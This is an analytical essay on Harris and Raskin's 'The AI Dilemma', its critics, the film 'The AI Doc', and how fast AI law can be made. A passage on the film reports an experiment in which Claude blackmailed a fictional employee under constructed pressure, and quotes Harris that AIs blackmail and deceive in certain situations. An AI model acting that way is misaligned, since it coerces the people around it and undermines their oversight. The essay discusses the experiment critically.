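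Some researchers at the leading companies now give similar numbers under their own names. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. A senior researcher at Anthropic also put it above 10 percent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). The worry is therefore not limited to outsiders, though it's unclear from these estimates how many of the researchers' colleagues agree.

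### Whether Harris answered

The journalist Kara Swisher raised the survey with Harris, describing it as not peer-reviewed and based on around 150 responses. According to the Daily Beast, he replied, "Don't trust one survey." The advice is good, but it is a poor defence of the talk, which had relied on a single survey.

The Daily Beast adds that "weeks later" Harris used the same figure in a *New York Times* essay with Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. If so, he repeated a claim he had just been warned about. But the essay may well have come first. It appeared on 24 March, as Fortune (2023) reported at the time, while the Center for Humane Technology's *Feed Drop* (2023), which re-ran the interview on 2 June, introduces it as recent.

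On 11 May, the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) published a longer reply to sceptics, *AI Myths and Misconceptions* (2023). Its notes address five objections to the talk's case, none of them about the survey. The objections include that AI's benefits outweigh its harms, that companies must release models quickly to learn how to make them safe, and that slowing down would hand the lead to China. On the benefits, CHT asks how many of AI's solutions a dysfunctional society could use.

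### Moral panic

More broadly, Weiss-Blatt accuses Harris of creating moral panics, waves of public fear out of proportion to the danger. She argues that *The AI Dilemma* reuses the methods of *The Social Dilemma* by presenting a technology as a monster with godlike power over people and then asserting as fact that it caused the harm.

She is right about causation. Harris said that social media had been enough to "break humanity", and the experiments described earlier don't support so sweeping a claim. He was no more careful in a later conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris, also transcribed by The Singju Post, where he said that "literally everything" CHT had predicted about social media had happened. Even if those predictions came true, that wouldn't show that social media was the cause. Doubt about causation weakens the talk's main precedent for harm from AI. The argument about entanglement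 holds up better because it depends only on governments having found social media hard to regulate.

The complaint about monsters is only partly fair. Harris and Raskin called the new models "Gollem-class AIs", after the clay creature of Jewish folklore. But Harris also told the audience that he was not saying these systems had minds or goals, and Weiss-Blatt leaves that out.

Steven Levy, a veteran technology journalist who was in the audience, made a similar case in *Wired* in March 2023 under the headline "How to Start an AI Panic". According to the Daily Beast's summary, he compared the tone of *The Social Dilemma* to *Reefer Madness*, the 1930s film about the horrors of marijuana. The Daily Beast itself argues that too much caution also does harm, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more carbon emissions. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to presume a technology unsafe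 until its makers prove otherwise, because people who go without a useful invention are harmed too, and they are much harder to count.

### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, an American historian of technology, coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts an industry's inflated claims about its products and turns them into warnings. Weiss-Blatt applies the word to the talk. The charge seems plausible, since much of Harris and Raskin's material came from AI companies' demonstrations and from people who worked there, and a company may not object to claims that its product could end civilisation.

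Unlike the charge of moral panic, the charge that claims about AI's abilities were inflated can now be checked against the progress AI has made since. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, the public and even AI experts had expected too little progress, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. So the industry's claims were a little inflated, but the people who dismissed them as hype were less accurate.

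The talk's predictions have a mixed record. Raskin noted that forecasters in 2021 had expected AI to score 52 percent on competition mathematics after four years, and that it had passed 50 percent in less than one. He thought AI would probably get 100 percent on such tests by the end of 2023. It didn't, but it came close within about two more years. He also said that 2023 was the year in which "all content-based verification breaks", meaning that nobody could trust a voice or a face on a screen any more. Faking both has become much easier, but not all such verification has broken. He said 2024 would be "the last human election", meaning that whoever had the most computing power would win from then on. The experiments described earlier found that chatbots can move voters, but that falls far short of computing power deciding elections.

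Harris and Raskin also made progress sound more mysterious than it was. They described models that couldn't do arithmetic until, at a certain size, they suddenly could, and said no one could predict when. A few weeks later, the Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. If only perfect answers count, steady improvement can look like a sudden leap. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time gets the whole answer right only 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵). At 90 percent per digit the figure is 59 percent, and at 99 percent it is 95 percent.

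The rapid progress in AI since 2023 has badly weakened the charge that Harris and Raskin exaggerated what AI would be able to do, but it has no bearing on whether they misused the survey.

### The AI Doc

The talk also led to a film, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, which opened in cinemas on 27 March 2026. Roher, who is about to become a father, asks pessimists, optimists and the heads of three AI companies what kind of world his child will live in. The producers have said that Harris approached them after the release of ChatGPT, and that they chose AI as their next subject after watching *The AI Dilemma*. Harris takes a position between the pessimists and the optimists, and the film ends with his call to action.

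In her Techdirt review, *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt objects that the film gives people who predict extinction without evidence the same standing as leading computer scientists. The AI Impacts surveys count against part of her objection. If between 38 and 51 percent of published researchers see a 10 percent risk of something like extinction, a film about AI can hardly leave the subject out. But the median answer was only 5 or 10 percent, very far from the "abrupt extermination" that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes in the film.

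She also identifies claims that go unchallenged in the film, such as one about an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude blackmailed a fictional employee. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher who has worked with CHT, says in the film that the model "learned to do that on its own". Weiss-Blatt replies that Anthropic's researchers went through hundreds of prompts and put heavy pressure on the model before they got this result. Both accounts are incomplete. Nobody trained the model to blackmail people, but the researchers did build a situation that pushed it towards blackmail. Harris put it better when he told The Great Simplification that AIs blackmail and deceive people "when you put them in certain situations".

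Another of her points fails. She writes that Harris has argued against looking to AI for help with cancer, and quotes him telling the broadcaster Glenn Beck in 2023 that he wouldn't have accepted a cure for his late mother if the world went extinct a year later. Almost anyone would refuse that trade. People disagree about whether AI really offers it, and the quotation gives no reason to think it does.

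Weiss-Blatt has a better case about Harris's place in the middle. She reports that CHT received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk, partly for "messaging cohesion" among groups working on that risk. The film closes with a code that viewers can scan to join a campaign, which she says is CHT's own and includes content from the institute.

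## Whether institutions can keep pace, and what would help them

*The AI Doc* ends with a call for political action, which can only work if political institutions can act in time. Harris thinks they currently can't. In his 2023 interview with Issues in Science and Technology, he said that the governance of technology needs "as fast of an evolutionary update loop" as technology itself. If institutions are too slow to notice changes and revise the rules, as he argues in step 3, then technology must slow down or governance must speed up (step 5).

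### The timetable

The table counts the months from Harris and Raskin's warning of 9 March 2023 until the main laws on advanced AI take effect. The American dates come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, both published in 2026. The European dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026.

| Law | Takes effect | Months after the warning |
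| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53: published safety frameworks, incident reports | January 2026 | 34 |
| New York's RAISE Act: similar, with reports due within 72 hours | January 2027 | 46 |
| Illinois's SB 315: similar, with yearly outside audits from 2028 | January 2027 | 46 |
| EU AI Act: stand-alone high-risk systems | December 2027 | 57 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2028 | 65 |

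Companies move much faster. On 18 November 2026 Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks, as Artificial Analysis reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At that rate a company would release about 85 models in the 34 months before California's law took effect.

The EU started early and still fell behind. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 without a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, and legislators had to add one during negotiations. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the technical standards for high-risk systems. The bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August, and by October 2026 they had published one standard.

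Partly for this reason, the EU postponed the high-risk rules, which were due in August 2026 and August 2027. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery (2026), and the change took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the delay only gave the EU more time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so a faster timetable would not have satisfied her.

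These dates support step 3. They don't show how much the slowness matters.

### How fast law needs to be

One law can cover many releases. The New York and California laws place duties on developers, so a new model from a large company falls under them without another vote. Like the bank capital rules described earlier, each is a single response to many possible disturbances. Counting releases therefore exaggerates the lag. A better measure is how often a new product falls outside the existing rules, as general-purpose models did in Europe.

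Many older laws also apply to AI. In Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt attacks the claim in *The AI Doc* that selling a sandwich involves more regulation than developing AI. She quotes Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, saying that "AI is covered by existing laws", and lists consumer protection, anti-discrimination and employment law among them. This is a good answer for fraud or biased hiring but a poor one for catastrophes, because liability law mostly works after the harm, and no court can make a company pay more than it owns. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues for safety regulation in addition to liability in a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

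Slow procedures such as hearings, comment periods and court review also have a purpose, which is to let people object to a rule before it binds them. If a government revised its rules every two weeks, people would have little chance to object, and companies would hardly know what to comply with.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, question whether law should be compared with the pace of AI releases at all. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that it will affect society only as fast as people and organisations change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor set out the underlying view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. If they are right, law has to keep up with adoption,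 which is much slower than releases.

Slow adoption is more reassuring about hospitals than about crime, because a hospital has to retrain its staff and satisfy its regulators before AI changes much, but a fraudster with a voice-cloning program doesn't. Kapoor and his colleagues call for serious reform of institutions and for resilience, meaning a society better able to absorb harm, rather than relying on slow adoption to keep people safe. They accept that slowing change can gain valuable time, but they object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself.

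### The double bind

Harris argues that people lose faith in institutions that ignore a problem, but that when institutions act, the most cynical reading of their motives spreads furthest on social media and defeats the attempt. He calls this a "double bind". His example is again the Disinformation Governance Board, which the US Department of Homeland Security announced in April 2022, suspended three weeks later and closed in August.

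The board is a weak example. The department created it by internal decision, without a vote in Congress, and announced it without clearly explaining what it would do. People would have been wary of an agency with its own police forces taking up disinformation even without an algorithm. If anything, the episode counts in favour of slow procedure.

Harris concluded that regulation is "almost impossible" in such a crisis of legitimacy, but the successes he later listed suggest otherwise. In the Center for Humane Technology's April 2026 podcast *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*, he said that 45 American states had addressed sexually explicit deepfakes and that several countries were banning social media for children. Legislators did this in the same media environment. He also said that accountability for social media took 13 years to go from seeming impossible to happening, which is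 evidence that institutions can act, though slowly.

He also describes a "downward spiral", in which technology erodes trust, distrust blocks regulation, and unregulated technology erodes more trust. Suppose each loss of trust causes a further loss *k* times as large. The decline continues without limit only if *k* is 1 or more. If *k* is 0.5, the losses add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2 times the original loss, and the decline levels off. Harris said that making social media 10 percent less toxic would only slow the spiral. If that also cut *k* by 10 percent, he would be right only if *k* started above about 1.1, and nobody has measured *k*.

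### Ozone and lead

If complexity is the reason institutions fail, they should do worst on the problems that are hardest to understand. Tetraethyl lead and CFCs make a good comparison because the American engineer Thomas Midgley played a leading part in developing both. Tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking, and CFCs are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans.

British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985. In September 1987, 28 months later, governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving their use of the main CFCs. The chemistry was difficult, and the research flights that tied the hole firmly to CFCs were still under way when the diplomats signed. (A fairer clock might start in 1974, when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy ozone. That makes it 13 years.)

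Lead was a much simpler problem, since doctors had known for centuries that it was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers died after exposure to a lead additive for petrol at the New Jersey refinery that made it, and in 1925 public health experts warned a federal conference that exhaust fumes could slowly poison the public. For decades the leading authority on the additive's safety was Robert Kehoe, a scientist paid by the industry, who insisted that critics prove harm before the government restricted anything. The United States completed its ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

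So governments dealt much faster with the problem that was harder to understand. Commercial interests explain a good deal of this. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, endorsed international limits in 1986 and could hope to sell the substitutes. The makers of the lead additive had a profitable patented product, and one of the obvious alternatives was ordinary alcohol. DuPont also made the lead additive, so it's hard to attribute the difference to one company being wiser than another.

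Two cases are too few to establish a general rule, and complexity did play a part in the lead case. Harm from small doses over many years was difficult to prove, so demanding proof was an effective way to delay action.

The Montreal Protocol is also the best example of a working process for updating rules as evidence changes. Scientific panels review the evidence at least every four years, and member countries can then tighten the cuts on substances already covered without ratifying a new treaty. In 1990 they replaced the planned halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out.

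### Whose wisdom

The lead case also shows the problem with talking about "our" lack of wisdom. The public health experts and the additive's makers both knew about the warnings, but they wanted different things. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a similar objection about AI. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Karpf replied that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

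CHT acknowledges this. Tristan Harris told Issues in Science and Technology that companies in an arms race have "no incentive for wisdom". In his conversation with Sam Harris, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he said that "incentives are the problem with the world". On The Great Simplification, he agreed that the benefits of AI would probably go to a small group of people.

But a race and a conflict of interest need different remedies. In the earlier example, the two companies rushing to release a model both had a reason to welcome a rule. The makers of leaded petrol fought a ban because it would have destroyed their business. Harris hopes that people will steer away from the danger once everyone knows that everyone else sees it. That could work for a race, but it won't stop a company or government that expects to win, so somebody has to overrule it.

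CHT's proposals mostly try to change incentives. In his 2025 TED talk, Harris called for product liability, protection for whistleblowers and limits on AI companions for children. CHT's *The AI Roadmap* (2026) sets out seven principles, covering safety and transparency, a duty of care, human well-being, work, rights, international limits and the balance of power. Transparency would give regulators knowledge that only the companies have now, and a duty of care would make companies bear more of the cost of foreseeable harm. Both would help close the gap. The principles on work and rights are mainly about who gains and who loses, and would matter just as much if there were no gap.

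One of Harris's more unusual ideas for social media is to treat attention the way California treats electricity. He pointed out on the podcast *Modern Wisdom*, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), that the state charges heavy users more and puts the extra money into clean energy instead of the utility's profits. Similarly, platforms would keep the revenue from a first tier of people's time, and revenue beyond that would go into a common fund for better designs. This would weaken the motive to keep people scrolling, though someone would have to decide where the first tier ends.

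### Slowing the technology

Harris's 2023 example of slowing down was the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The major laboratories carried on. The letter was not binding, and each company could expect its rivals to continue.

Amodei proposes slowing AI progress by law. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up", which is close to Harris's wording. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that a second essay followed on 30 November. That essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would limit how fast AI can improve AI. Companies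 would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

A fixed wait slows development proportionally more when development is already fast. If a company takes six months to build each new model and does nothing useful while it waits, a 90-day wait stretches the cycle to about nine months. If AI later cuts the building time to one month, the same wait stretches the cycle from one month to four. The rule would therefore have the most effect if AI research sped up sharply, which is what Amodei fears. A 14-day wait would have much less effect, stretching a one-month cycle to about a month and a half. In practice, staff and older models would keep working during the wait, so the real effects would be smaller.

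Ninety days is less than a tenth of the time between Harris's warning and California's law. A ninety-day wait is long enough to test a model but much too short to pass a law in response to the results, so it is useful only if somebody already has the authority to act. Amodei's outline does include government power to block risky training.

Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, doubts that this is enough. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so he wants an immediate pause and then an international deal. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and because the benefits are large.

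CHT's position on pausing AI development is unclear. It signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose demands include a moratorium on superintelligence until it is scientifically proven safe, according to TechCrunch's *A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen*. Yet on *Modern Wisdom* Harris said he didn't want to sound like "some kind of pause or stop person" and would defer to AI's builders, who he believes would prefer to stop.

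Any international limit needs inspection, and Harris cites nuclear weapons as a precedent. In the 1960s Robert Oppenheimer thought it was too late to control their spread, but governments later developed satellite monitoring, seismic sensors and an inspection system. This is encouraging evidence that institutions can learn to do such work, but less encouraging about how quickly they can do it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, 25 years after the first test, and by then five countries had the bomb.

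### Citizens' panels and online deliberation

Harris recommends the work of Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, as a way to speed up governance. The vTaiwan process uses Polis, a program in which people post short statements and vote on one another's. They can't reply directly, which removes most of the reward for insults. The software groups people who vote alike and picks out statements that win support across the groups. In 2015 participants split over the taxi company Uber, but both sides agreed on points such as insurance for passengers. The government used the results in new rules.

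By 2018 vTaiwan had dealt with 26 issues, about 80 percent of which had led to government action, Chris Horton reported in MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws*. But the participants were volunteers, most of the issues were about the digital economy, and the government could ignore the results. Use of vTaiwan declined in later years.

Harris also proposes panels of about 100 representative citizens who hear experts for three days and then recommend a policy. He told Issues in Science and Technology that "you can't disagree with the legitimacy of that proposal", but people do, and similar assemblies have had mixed results. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and 66 percent of voters agreed the next year. In 2024, Irish voters heavily rejected two constitutional changes based on a later assembly's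 proposals, which the government had reworded. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them.

Even in Ireland's successful case, about a year and a half passed between the assembly's first meeting on abortion and the referendum. Panels can make a decision easier to accept, but they add a stage to the process, so they seem more useful against the double bind than against the slow update loop.

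AI could make deliberation easier. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested a Google DeepMind system on small groups in Britain. Participants wrote down their opinions, and the model drafted statements that the group might support, then revised them after the participants critiqued them. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. However, a statement that everyone can endorse may still be vague or wrong, and whoever runs the model could bias its output.

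In April 2026 Harris announced a national online dialogue on AI, and imagined a web page on which 600,000 people had voted and 96 percent wanted international limits. Such a result would be good publicity but weak evidence of public opinion, because the voters would be self-selected. It's also much easier to agree that there should be limits than to agree on what they should be.

### Self-improving governance

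Training is the least disruptive remedy, but Harris expects little from it alone. He said in 2023 that a Hippocratic oath for technologists would not produce the level of responsibility needed. A well-trained engineer still works for a company that is racing its competitors. Training legislators may do more. The Center for Humane Technology's *AI Legislative Guide* explains the main issues to them, but they also need staff who can check what lobbyists and campaigners tell them. The US Congress had such staff in its Office of Technology Assessment until it stopped funding the office in 1995.

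Harris calls his most ambitious proposal "self-improving governance". On *Modern Wisdom* he suggested using AI to search all existing laws for those that no longer serve a purpose and to rewrite others for modern technology. He added that technology would probably have to slow down as well.

AI can read statutes faster than people can, but reading and drafting are only part of making law. If they took up 30 percent of California's 34 months and AI made them ten times faster, the total would fall to about 25 months, because hearings, bargaining and votes would take as long as before. Europe's high-risk rules were late partly because committees had not agreed on standards, and faster drafting would not have settled their disagreements.

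Legislatures could save much more time only by letting AI make some of the decisions or by approving changes they had not properly read. Harris objects to self-improving AI because no human process could check it, and the same objection would apply to laws rewritten that way. The Montreal Protocol avoids the problem by speeding up a narrow kind of decision. Its members agreed in advance which limits they could tighten and who would review the science, and they still vote on every change.
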